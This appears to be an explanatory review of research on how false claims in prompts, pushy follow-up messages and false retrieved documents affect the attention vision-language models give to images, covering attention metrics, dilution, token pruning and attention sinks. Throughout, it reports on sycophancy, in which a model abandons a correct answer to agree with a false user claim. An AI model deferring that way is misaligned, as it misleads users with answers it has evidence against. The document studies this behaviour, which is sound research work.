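# How misleading text affects the attention vision-language models give to images

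## How attention to an image is measured when the prompt makes a false claim

Vision-language models are language models that accept images as well as text. Given an image and a question, they write an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Several research groups have documented deference in these models, which means that a model gives the answer a false claim asserts, although it answers correctly without the claim. For example, a model that correctly counts one person in a picture will often agree when told that there are two. Researchers call forms of deference sycophancy, gaslighting or prompt-induced hallucination, depending on how the false claim reaches the model.

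A common explanation for why models accept a false claim about an image is that the claim pulls attention away from the image. Attention is the mechanism through which each step of the model's computation draws on earlier parts of the input. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, concluded that sycophancy results from too little attention to the image in the model's higher layers. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Deceive Me*, attributed the problem to attention sinks, tokens that absorb a great deal of attention and carry little content. The explanation is attractive partly because anyone who has the model's files can print the attention weights and check it. But there are several ways to add up the weights, and two of the resulting totals can move in opposite directions for the same model and image.

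### From a picture to a row of weights

A vision encoder, which is a separate network, first cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connecting network then converts those vectors to the format the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many of these experiments, cuts a 336 by 336 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid, which produces 576 image tokens. The number of tokens varies widely between models. BLIP-2 compresses the image into a small number of tokens. In *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B used 3,584 image tokens against an average of about 119 text tokens on exam-style questions with pictures.

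The model then places the image tokens in the same sequence as the text. The usual order is the system prompt (the standing instructions), the image, the question, and then the answer as the model writes it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, call this the single-stream design and describe it as dominant. The image has no separate channel, so it can affect the answer only through the language model's ordinary attention.

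Within one layer, attention works as follows. Every token has a query vector and a key vector. To update token i, the model takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token that i can read, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives one raw score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score of k) over all tokens k that i can read

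The attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if the combined weight of the others falls. Token i receives a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to. Each layer has several attention heads, which run this computation in parallel with different learned projections. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token has 1,024 separate sets of weights.

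Each set is like one row of a table, with the attending token at the left and the tokens it attends to along the top. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so when the image comes before the text, as it usually does, the model encodes the image the same way whether or not the question is misleading. A false claim can change only how later tokens use the image. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) therefore save time by encoding each image once and reusing the result for every question about it.

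### Which row, and which average

Papers differ in which rows of the attention matrix they use. Basavaraj and Chandel use the row for the last prompt token, the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Wu and colleagues average over all the answer tokens. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, also use the answer tokens but keep each step separate, so they can track attention as the model generates its answer. Jiao and colleagues sum the attention on the image for each head at each token position, including those in the question, because they want to pick out particular heads to modify.

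Measured attention to an image depends on which answer tokens are included. Leng and colleagues split the sequence into system prompt, image, question and answer, and found in two Qwen models that as the answer gets longer, the image's share of attention shrinks and the share going to the model's own earlier words grows. Measuring at the first answer token will therefore tend to show more attention to the image than averaging over a long answer, even with the same model and image.

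Most of these papers average attention over all heads, but they treat layers differently. Wu and colleagues pool the first two, the middle two and the last two layers; Li and colleagues analyze each layer separately; Leng and colleagues report both an average over all layers and results for each layer. Averaging is convenient, but it can hide a large change in a single head. In an invented example, one head out of 32 puts 0.90 of its attention on the image and the other 31 each put 0.10 there, so the mean is 0.125. If a false claim lowers that one head to 0.10, the mean drops only to 0.10. This could be mistaken for noise, even though the one head that attended mostly to the image no longer does.

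Zhang and colleagues instead report the raw scores before softmax, which are not shares of attention. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so a ratio between two average raw scores does not correspond to any fixed ratio between weights.

### Three measures

Suppose the rows and the averaging are settled. Write V for the total attention on the image tokens and T for the total on the text tokens, with m image tokens and n text tokens. The simplest measure is the visual attention share:

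visual attention share = V / (V + T)

The other two come from Wu and colleagues, who wanted to compare models with very different token counts. The Modality Dominance Index compares the average text token with the average image token:

Modality Dominance Index = (T / n) / (V / m)

Above 1, one text token receives more attention on average than one image token, a pattern that Wu and colleagues call text dominance and found in most of the models they tested. The Attention Efficiency Index sets text's share of the attention against text's share of the tokens:

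Attention Efficiency Index = (T / (T + V)) / (n / (n + m))

The sycophancy literature also mostly uses a per-token ratio, but inverted. In each layer, Li and colleagues divide mean attention per image token by mean attention per text token, which is essentially the inverse of the dominance index. A higher value therefore means relatively more attention to the image, whereas a higher dominance index means relatively less. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses relative attention per token, which is the average for one section of the input divided by the average for the whole input. When the input consists only of text and image, this measure for text is the same as the efficiency index.

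The two indices partly measure the same thing. For a single row, the efficiency index lies between 1 and the dominance index. It also cannot exceed (n + m) / n, so its maximum is 10 when text makes up a tenth of the tokens. Published pairs of figures may not fit these bounds exactly, because Wu and colleagues compute the two indices from quantities averaged differently across many questions.

The dominance index also depends heavily on how many tokens the encoder makes. If the image and the text each get half of the attention, the index is about 30 for Qwen2.5-VL, with 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens. It is about 5 for LLaVA-1.5, with 576 image tokens and the average of 117 text tokens that Wu and colleagues counted.

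### A worked example, with invented numbers

For example, a prompt might have 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, and in one head of one layer the image tokens might together receive 0.36 of the attention and the text tokens 0.64. An average text token then gets 0.64 / 64 = 0.01, and an average image token gets 0.36 / 576 = 0.000625. The dominance index is the ratio of these two averages, 16. The efficiency index is the text's share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens, 0.64 / 0.10 = 6.4.

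If a false claim adds 16 tokens that score the same as the other text, they contribute another 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 before normalisation. Softmax then divides everything by the new total of 1.16, so the image's share falls to 0.36 / 1.16, or about 0.31. The last column of the table shows the case where each token of the claim draws twice as much attention as an ordinary text token.

| | No claim | Claim scores like other text | Claim draws double |
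|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attention share | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Mean weight per image token | 0.00063 | 0.00054 | 0.00047 |
| Mean weight per text token | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0091 |
| Modality Dominance Index | 16 | 16 | 19.2 |
| Attention Efficiency Index | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

In the middle column, the image loses about a seventh of its share of attention only because the claim makes the text longer. A true sentence of the same length would have the same effect. The per-token ratio does not change in this column, because softmax reduces attention to every existing token by the same factor. It changes only when the claim attracts more attention than ordinary text does. The efficiency index is misleading because it falls in both the middle and last columns. It falls even in the last, where text has gained on the image per token, because the claim also raises text's share of the tokens.

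The ratio is exactly constant only within a single head. Dilution differs between heads, so the ratio can shift slightly when a paper averages over them. The image does contribute less to the update when its share drops from 0.36 to 0.31, whatever the cause, but the drop is not enough to show that the falsehood of the added text contributed to it.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, measured attention before and after adding a user's opinion to the prompt. At layer 5, attention to image tokens fell to 0.667 of its earlier value and attention to text tokens to 0.774. At layer 10 the figures were 0.587 and 0.660. If image and text made up the whole input and these were total shares, both could not fall at once, so the figures are presumably per-token averages or exclude the added words. The image-to-text ratio fell by about 14% at layer 5 and 11% at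 layer 10. Most of the drop in attention to the image was therefore shared by the text and looks like dilution, but a smaller part was not. Pi and colleagues conclude that attention to text holds up better than attention to the image, which their figures support. They add that the image's disadvantage is sharpest in deeper layers, but these figures don't really support that, since the gap is slightly narrower at layer 10 than at layer 5.

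### Three ways to mislead a model about a picture

Experimenters have put the false claim in three different places, and the place decides how much of a problem dilution is.

In the first arrangement, the user rejects a correct answer. Li and colleagues have the model answer a multiple-choice question about an image, then send a second user message that asks it to answer again and pushes a particular wrong option. Jiao and colleagues similarly give the model the image, question and options, followed by its own answer and a misleading statement, such as a claim that there are two people in the picture when there is one. Pi and colleagues have a version that only tells the model that its answer is wrong and that it should try again, without naming an alternative. In all three designs, the model's first answer and the second user message make the sequence longer, so the share of attention on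 the image would be expected to fall between the two answers even if the user were polite and truthful. A fairer control would be a second message of the same length without the false claim.

A request can also take the false claim for granted. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies requests that overstate a count, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when the picture shows three. An honest request and a misleading one can then differ only in the number, so the text stays the same length. Pi and colleagues' single-message tests are similar, but the user asks a question and then hesitantly suggests an answer, which makes the text longer.

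Finally, the claim can come from a document. Many systems fetch text from a collection and place it in the prompt next to the image, and that text can be wrong. Basavaraj and Chandel create a false document by replacing the answer in a correct caption with a similar one, such as another animal or a similar colour. The two documents differ only in that answer, so here too length hardly changes. They compare a true document with a false one, rather than a prompt with a document and a prompt without one.

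These are different situations for the model, and a result from one may not carry over to the others. A user who insists applies something like social pressure. A document is evidence, and the model can be right to believe it. Basavaraj and Chandel point out that the model should trust a clear document over an image it can barely make out. Papers also differ in how they count giving in. Pi and colleagues' flip rate counts any change of answer after an opinion, including a change from wrong to right. Of the two rates they report, only the sycophancy rate measures deference, because it is limited to questions that the model first got right and then got wrong under a false opinion.

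### Two questions that are easy to run together

The idea that misleading text draws attention away from the image, and so the model gives in, combines two hypotheses. The first is that a false claim lowers visual attention, which can be tested by measuring attention on the same image and question with and without the claim. The second is that, among questions that all come with a false claim, the model defers more often on those where its visual attention is low. Testing this requires comparing different items.

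A false claim can reduce visual attention without that reduction explaining which answers go wrong. This would happen if the claim lowered the visual share by 0.05 on every item, whether or not the model gave in. Low visual attention can also go with deference when the claim has not changed attention at all. For example, a tiny or blurred object may attract little attention and also leave the model unsure, which makes it more likely to defer. Dilution can produce the same pattern, because longer questions have a lower visual share and will also have more wrong answers if they happen to be harder.

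The usual statistic for comparing items is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Basavaraj and Chandel use low visual share as the score and answers that follow the false document as the positive cases. A value of 0.7 would mean that, if you drew at random one item where the model followed the document and one where it followed the image, the first would have the lower visual share seven times in ten. Liu and colleagues instead use AUROC to measure whether a layer gives more attention to the patches that human annotators marked as relevant than to the rest of the image, so their figures aren't comparable with Basavaraj and Chandel's.

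A correlation shows only that low visual attention and deference occur on the same items. An intervention changes the attention directly and checks whether the answers change too. Li and colleagues do this by raising the raw scores of the image tokens before softmax. Ablation is an intervention that switches off a component, such as one attention head, or replaces its output with an average, to see what depends on it. Wu and colleagues call their indices diagnostic statistics, not causal measures, and Basavaraj and Chandel also draw no causal conclusion from attention. Both papers cite earlier work arguing that attention weights do not explain a model's output.

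Measuring attention requires the model's weights. Companies that sell access to closed models return the text of the answer and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but never the attention. Basavaraj and Chandel ran one closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and could score only its written answers because the interface gave no token probabilities. Li and colleagues also tested Gemini and GPT-4V for sycophancy by matching the text of their replies. Outside researchers can therefore measure deference in nearly any model but attention only in open ones, and the open models in these experiments are mostly small, with around seven or eight billion parameters.

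## How much attention text receives before anyone misleads the model

Even when a prompt is truthful, a word of text usually draws more attention than a patch of the image, so a false claim acts on a model that already gives text more attention per token. Wu and colleagues made the broadest measurements of this baseline, running open models on images, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of linked items, fed to the model as tokens). Their prompts contained no false claims. For images they used MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions that excludes those a model could answer from the text alone.

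### Text dominance from layer to layer

The table gives their Modality Dominance Index at three depths of the network. The index is the average attention on a text token divided by the average attention on an image token.

| Model | First two layers | Middle two | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 |
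| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 |

Every value is above 1, so text dominates per token at every depth. In the two small models, the index keeps rising towards the output. In the two larger Qwen models, it peaks in the middle and then falls by half or more, so the common claim that text dominance grows with depth is only partly right.

These figures are rough. A separate table for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same benchmark shows the index rising from 1.58 to 17.37, which makes little difference. The conflict is more serious for Kimi-VL-A3B, from a third model family. One table shows its index rising from 2.27 to 28.39, but the per-token averages in the paper's appendix imply a fall from about 8.5 to 2.8. I would not use Kimi-VL as evidence that the index rises or falls with depth.

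### An index of 33 with most of the attention on the image

In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the index is 33.10, the image tokens still receive 54.4% of the attention because they outnumber the text tokens by about 30 to 1. The average question has 3,584 image tokens and about 119 text tokens. Each image token therefore gets about 0.00015 of the attention (0.544 / 3,584), and each text token gets about 0.0038 (0.456 / 119), which is 25 times as much. The published ratio is higher, at 33, because Wu and colleagues calculate attention per token separately for each question before averaging, and questions with very short texts raise the average.

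Text makes up 3% of the tokens and gets 46% of the attention at the end of the network. Whether that counts as neglect of the image depends on how much attention one thinks each token should get. The image gets 95.1% of the attention in the first two layers, close to its 97% share of the tokens, but its share of attention falls to 65.2% in the middle of the network and 54.4% at the end. The index reflects this decline, but a reader who saw only "33 times more attention to text" would probably not guess that the image still gets more attention in total.

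The index can also rank models in the wrong order. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a late-layer index half that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes it look much less dominated by text, but its image has only 576 tokens. By total attention, LLaVA is the more text-dominated of the two. Its published efficiency index of 3.36 implies that text holds about 57% of the attention in its last layers and the image about 43%. The separate tabulation puts the image's share even lower, at 28.4%. The most extreme case is VideoLLaMA3-7B, which reaches an index of 157.53 on questions about video clips even though the video holds 50.9% of the attention. Those inputs have about 15 text tokens and 2,300 video tokens.

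All these percentages are shares of the attention on the prompt and exclude attention to the words the model has already written. Some of the text's share may also go to attention sinks, so the index does not show how much attention the question itself receives.

### What happens when the input is copied

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance mainly to redundancy. Encoders for images, video and sound produce many tokens that largely repeat one another, and the attention that goes to the picture or the recording spreads thinly over them. They call this attention dilution. (Here dilution comes from splitting one input's attention among more of its own tokens, not from lengthening the text.)

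To test the idea, they kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times, using audio, time series and graphs but not images. The table shows the late-layer index, with its growth over the original input in brackets.

| Input and model | Original | Five times the tokens | Ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 (5.8×) | 8.70 (7.5×) |
| Time series, ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 (2.6×) | 16.25 (4.6×) |
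| Graph, GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 (3.5×) | 1.35 (6.8×) |

Copies add no information, so the rise cannot come from the text being more informative than the extra tokens. If each copy received the same raw score as its original, softmax would give them equal weight, and the index within one attention head would not change. If the audio instead received a fixed total amount of attention, ten times the tokens would multiply the index by ten. Most results fall between these two cases.

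Averaging over heads could explain much of this. In a head that already attends almost entirely to the audio, adding more copies of the audio can't add much to its total attention, so the weight per audio token drops. In a head that attends mostly to text, the text keeps nearly all its weight. The average over both heads then shows text gaining attention per token relative to audio, although no head has shifted attention from audio to text.

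Combining the published efficiency index with the token counts shows that the share of late-layer attention on the time series rises from 7.6% to about 12% when the model receives ten times as many tokens. For the graph, it rises from 14% to about 19%. In both models, the index moves towards text dominance even though text loses attention overall. The experiment establishes that the index depends on how many tokens an encoder produces, which is a good reason not to read a high index as a preference for text. It doesn't show that a model with many image tokens takes in less of the image. The paper also acknowledges that repeated tokens may disturb the model in other ways, for instance through their position information.

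GraphGPT-7B shows the opposite pattern from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where text receives more attention per token but the image receives more in total. GraphGPT-7B receives on average about 597 text tokens and only 24.5 graph tokens. Text takes 86% of its late-layer attention, but each graph token gets about five times as much as each text token, so the index is 0.20. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the graph tokens being few and dense with information. With ten times as many graph tokens, the index passes 1 and the model counts as text-dominant.

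However, attention depends on the kind of token as well as the number. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) compares the same reading passages as typed text and as speech. In two Qwen models, the typed passage drew 9.2 and 7.5 times as much attention per token as the spoken one. This fits the dilution account, since speech needs many more tokens for the same words. But video had more tokens than audio and drew only a quarter as much total attention at layer 2, which the number of tokens alone can't explain.

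### What happens when the image is removed

Removing an image tests more directly whether a model uses it. Wu and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five buckets by LLaVA-1.5-7B's dominance index and compared the model's accuracy with and without the image in each bucket. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10% in the bucket with the highest text dominance, but did not lower it in the bucket with the lowest.

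The model gave the image tokens the least relative attention on the questions where it depended on the image most, which is the opposite of what one would expect if low attention meant that the model ignored the image. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a misallocation, in which the model attends too little to the image where it matters, and they caution that the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark. They may be right that more attention would have helped, but the image still raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in the top bucket, so it's hard to say that the model ignored it there.

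Question length may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose text takes 70% of the attention in two questions, one with 40 text tokens and one with 160. Each text token in the short question then gets four times as much attention on average, and the index is four times as high. A short question also gives the model less to guess from without the image. Together, these effects would put the questions that most need the image in the bucket with the highest index, even if the model misjudged nothing.

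The paper's illustration suggests the opposite, using two biology questions put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On one, with an index of 2.3, the model gives 54% of its attention to a micrograph and correctly identifies the cilia. On the other, with an index of 7.1, the model gives 72% of its attention to text and misreads a labelled diagram of a neuron. Two chosen examples can't outweigh the bucket results, and both indices are well below the model's late-layer average of 33.10.

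A second removal test gives similar grounds for caution. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, 232 school science questions for grades 8 to 12, each with a picture and a written hint. The model answered 92.67% correctly with everything present, 68.10% without the image, and 57.33% without the image or the hint. The researchers stress how well the model does without the image, which is a fair point about the questions. Still, removing the image lowered accuracy by about 25 points, with or without the hint, even though text tokens had higher raw attention scores than image tokens in every layer, by a factor of about 2.5 on average.

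Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out dilution by adding up the raw scores for each kind of token, and text still had the higher total. That check is weak because some raw scores in LLaVA-1.6-7B are negative, and the researchers note that the sum then has no clear meaning. In that model, image tokens had the higher total only in the early layers.

### How a model can use an image it barely attends to

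One explanation is that the answer token can get information about the image through the question's tokens. Those tokens can attend to the image in earlier layers, and the answer token can then attend to them. The answer token's attention is then counted as attention to text, even though the information came from the image.

Some evidence suggests that text tokens do this kind of reading. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) showed models four worked examples, each a picture of coloured shapes with a label naming the odd one out, and then asked about a new picture. In the middle layers, the label in each example attended sharply to the right object in its picture, while the last token of the prompt hardly attended to the example pictures. Anyone measuring only the last token's attention would have concluded that the middle layers made little use of the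 examples.

Wang and Li then spread attention evenly across the image tokens. Accuracy on the task fell from 69.09% to 45.44% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, close to its accuracy with no worked examples (45.20%). Gemma-3-12B fell from 72.93% to 50.56%. Gemma-3-27B fell from 78.62% to 0%, and it seems more likely that this model stopped producing usable answers than that it only lost information from the image. The results for the other two models suggest that the pattern of attention within the image matters a great deal. Neither the image's share of attention nor the dominance index measures that pattern.

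### Removing nine image tokens in ten

For images, the closest counterpart to the copying experiment is pruning, or deleting tokens. Wu and colleagues deleted 50%, 75% or 90% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, either at random or by one of two rules, FastV and FasterVLM. FastV drops the tokens that get little attention inside the language model. FasterVLM works earlier, ranking patches by the attention they receive from a summary token in the vision encoder, so its choice doesn't depend on the question. The table shows the results for the 7B model with 90% removed, which leaves about 57 image tokens.

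| Condition | Late-layer index | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| Random removal | 3.49 | 30.29% |
| FastV | 3.51 | 33.35% |
| FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.70% |

The rise in accuracy from 33.23% to 33.70% is best read as no change, because the paper has no error bars and the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy in the 13B model, from 34.62% to 34.28%. Deleting nine in ten tokens did not measurably reduce accuracy as long as the method kept the right ones.

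Low average attention per image token doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses information, because the average is largely over hundreds of tokens that the model can do without. If these tokens repeat what their neighbours contain, or show background irrelevant to the question, giving them little attention loses no information that the model needs.

The index also does not track accuracy here. It fell by more than three quarters under FasterVLM while accuracy did not change. Random removal and FasterVLM produced almost the same index, yet their accuracies differed by 3.4 points. The lower index also comes with less attention on the image overall, although Wu and colleagues describe pruning as rebalancing the model's attention. Their efficiency figures imply that the image's share of attention in the last layers fell from about 43% to about 20% after FasterVLM's pruning, with no loss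 of accuracy.

Follow-up tests gave similar results. On 500 questions from MMBench, an easier general benchmark, LLaVA scored 73.4% with all its tokens. It scored 73.6% after informed removal of 75% of them, against 70.6% after random removal, and 72.6% after informed removal of 90%. On 2,000 questions about video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61% with all its video tokens, 64% after informed removal of half, and 58% after random removal of half.

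Randomly deleting 90% of the image lowered the 7B model's MMMU-Pro score by only three points, which suggests that many of the questions it gets right depend more on a general impression of the picture than on fine detail. But a question about small print or a distant object might depend on the patches that a pruning rule discards. Misleading claims about images are often about such details, like a wrong count or a wrong colour on a minor object, so the pruning result may understate the harm of losing patches in those cases.

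### Models that switch between text and image

In LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text receives more attention than images in the early, middle and late layers. Wang and Li measured relative attention per token from the last token of the prompt to the worked examples. Text led in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the lead alternated between text and images across the layers of Gemma-3-12B. Wang and Li infer from these attention maps that both models process images and text one after the other without properly combining them, but they did not test this separately. For a model like Gemma, an average over all layers describes few of its layers accurately, and a study that samples only two or three layers could find that either text or images dominate, depending on which layers it samples.

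Models that process audio and video as well as text show a stronger preference for text. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, found that text tokens received 81.29% of attention across all layers in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56.29% in VideoLLaMA2. In heatmaps of Qwen's last layer, the audio and video tokens were nearly blank. They therefore discarded the attention on text and rescaled the rest before comparing audio with video. The shifts they report, such as more attention to video when the question concerns what is visible, occur within the remaining attention, which is about 19% of the total in Qwen.

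Chen and colleagues connect the attention text receives to how easily text misleads the models. A false one-word caption before the question cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on visual questions from 76.68% to 37.81%. Accuracy fell less for VideoLLaMA2, which gives text a smaller share of its attention. This fits the idea that text-heavy attention makes a model easier to mislead, but two models are too few to establish it, and the attention figures come from prompts without the false caption.

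Other work on such models finds that the balance of attention depends strongly on the layer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that the text of the request takes 60–100% of attention in all layers, despite having the fewest tokens. Audio gets 40–50% in the first few layers and then almost nothing, while video climbs to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. The study also found that audio tokens decoded at intermediate layers still represented recognisable sounds, such as typing on a keyboard, so the information was present in the network even though later layers gave it hardly any attention.

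High attention can be just as misleading, because a model may attend to an input without taking information from it. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) describes a model in which the last token attends mostly to text until layer 31, where attention to the video jumps and stays high. A few tokens, usually the first in each frame, cause the jump and look like attention sinks. From that layer onwards, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the video, then from all the text to the video, and then from all the text to both video and audio. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test was 42.24%, 42.31% and 42.52% respectively, and they concluded that no information from the video or the sound passes through those layers.

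## Attention sinks and why they distort the figures

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that vision-language models have attention sinks in both the text and the image. Sinks usually carry little content, so attention can move onto or off them without changing how much information the model takes from the image.

### Text sinks and the softmax rule

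Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to run language models on text of unlimited length. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but it made Llama-2-13B much worse at predicting text. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens from the start of the sequence, but their content hardly mattered.

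The first token often receives a very large share of attention. In GPT2-Medium, an early language model, it received 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens.

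The usual explanation for attention sinks is softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1. The head therefore cannot attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is relevant. In an invented example, a head reads 100 irrelevant tokens that all score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of their value vectors (the information each token passes on) to the token it is updating. If the first token scores 7 instead, it takes 92% of the attention and the other 99 tokens share 8%. As long as the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head then adds very little, so attending to the sink effectively turns the head off.

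Gu and colleagues found this arrangement in LLaMA3-8B. The first token has unusually short key and value vectors, but its key points in much the same direction as other tokens' queries, so it still gets the highest score. They also trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, and found no sinks. This is good evidence that the softmax rule is at least part of the cause.

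Xiao and colleagues think the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer separates this token from the others, and a few neurons then give it a very large hidden state (the vector a token carries from layer to layer). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent attention from blending too much information between tokens, a problem called over-mixing.

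Vision-language models inherit text sinks from the language models inside them. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured question attention, the average attention that the question's tokens give to each other token. In seven models whose layers all attend to the whole sequence, a single text token took between 49% and 77% of this attention. That token was the first in the sequence in six of the models and a line break in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B. Both tokens come before the image and the question, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so neither can hold any information about the image or the question. A visual attention share still counts all of this as attention to text.

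### Image tokens that behave like text sinks

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B attract heavy attention from every word. The same patches stand out whether the model is processing "knife" or "cup", although they show neither object.

They traced the pattern to the hidden states. In LLaMA-2, the language model that LLaVA-1.5-7B builds on, sink tokens have very large values in two particular dimensions, numbers 1415 and 2533. The irrelevant image tokens have very large values in the same two dimensions, while tokens that show the relevant object do not. Kang and colleagues turned this into a detection rule, where x is the hidden state entering a layer:

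sink value = largest |x[d]| over the sink dimensions d / root mean square of all entries of x

A token counts as a sink if its value is at least 20. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so at a value of 20, one dimension holds about a tenth of the vector's squared length. The rule doesn't depend on attention, so some tokens it flags receive little attention. Kang and colleagues disregard those tokens because they contribute little either way.

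Sinks lie mostly in the background. In one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in background regions, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. The differences are modest because background covers most of a typical photograph.

To test whether the model uses sink tokens, Kang and colleagues gave them zero weight whenever a text token attended to the image. LLaVA's performance hardly changed on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, but it dropped considerably when they masked the same number of random image tokens instead. The drop is surprising, because LLaVA lost only three points on a different benchmark when Wu and colleagues deleted 90% of its image tokens at random. Part of the drop may come from the procedure, since Kang and colleagues chose new random tokens at every layer. They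 acknowledge this, and also that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state unlike those in training. In a second measurement that doesn't depend on masking, they multiplied each token's attention weight by the vector it passes on, and found that sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

Visual Attention Redistribution is based on the conclusion that the attention on sinks is spare. The method applies only to heads that seem to attend to image content. A head qualifies if it gives at least 20% of its attention to the image and a large enough share of that goes to tokens other than sinks. The minimum share is between 50% and 90%, depending on the task. In these heads, the method takes 60% of the attention on all sinks, in the text as well as the image, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

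Scores improved on every benchmark for all six models, often by a point or less. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 84.76% to 85.87% on POPE. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head instead, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero. They chose the settings using a tenth of the questions from some of the same benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about the smaller gains.

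### Sinks in ten newer models

Zhang and colleagues looked for visual sinks in ten models from four families. They used V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large photographs, with boxes marking the objects the questions ask about. They call an image token a sink if it lies outside the box and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if all the image's tokens shared that attention equally. Qwen3-VL makes about 3,300 tokens from a V* image and Gemma-4 about 1,080, so a sink must hold at least about 3% of the image's attention in Qwen3-VL and about 9% in Gemma-4.

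The table gives the results at the layer where sinks hold the largest share, leaving out the first quarter of each network.

| Model | Language model inside | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of attention on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% |
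| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues call a model sink-bearing if the share is above 15%, which applies to the first seven. This threshold is arbitrary, and Qwen3-VL-2B exceeds it on two sets of higher-resolution images, with 17% and 20%. The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and only InternVL3.5-8B is sink-bearing.

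Gu and colleagues' work on text sinks suggested how to recognise visual sinks. If a text sink attracts attention because of the direction of its key, image tokens that become sinks the same way should have keys pointing in that direction too. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average image key from both the token's key and the text sink's key, then take the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. This score separated sinks from other image tokens with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven models that had sinks.

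They tested the overall size of the hidden state as the signature Kang and colleagues had used. It identified sinks almost perfectly in the first four models, but its AUROC was only 0.25 in Gemma-4-E2B. Kang and colleagues' rule is slightly different, though, because it uses particular dimensions. When sinks are this rare, a detector can also have a high AUROC even if most of the tokens it ranks highest aren't sinks. In Gemma-4-E2B, the cosine has an AUROC of 0.99, but only 7% of the tokens it ranks highest are sinks, because other tokens point even more closely towards the text sink.

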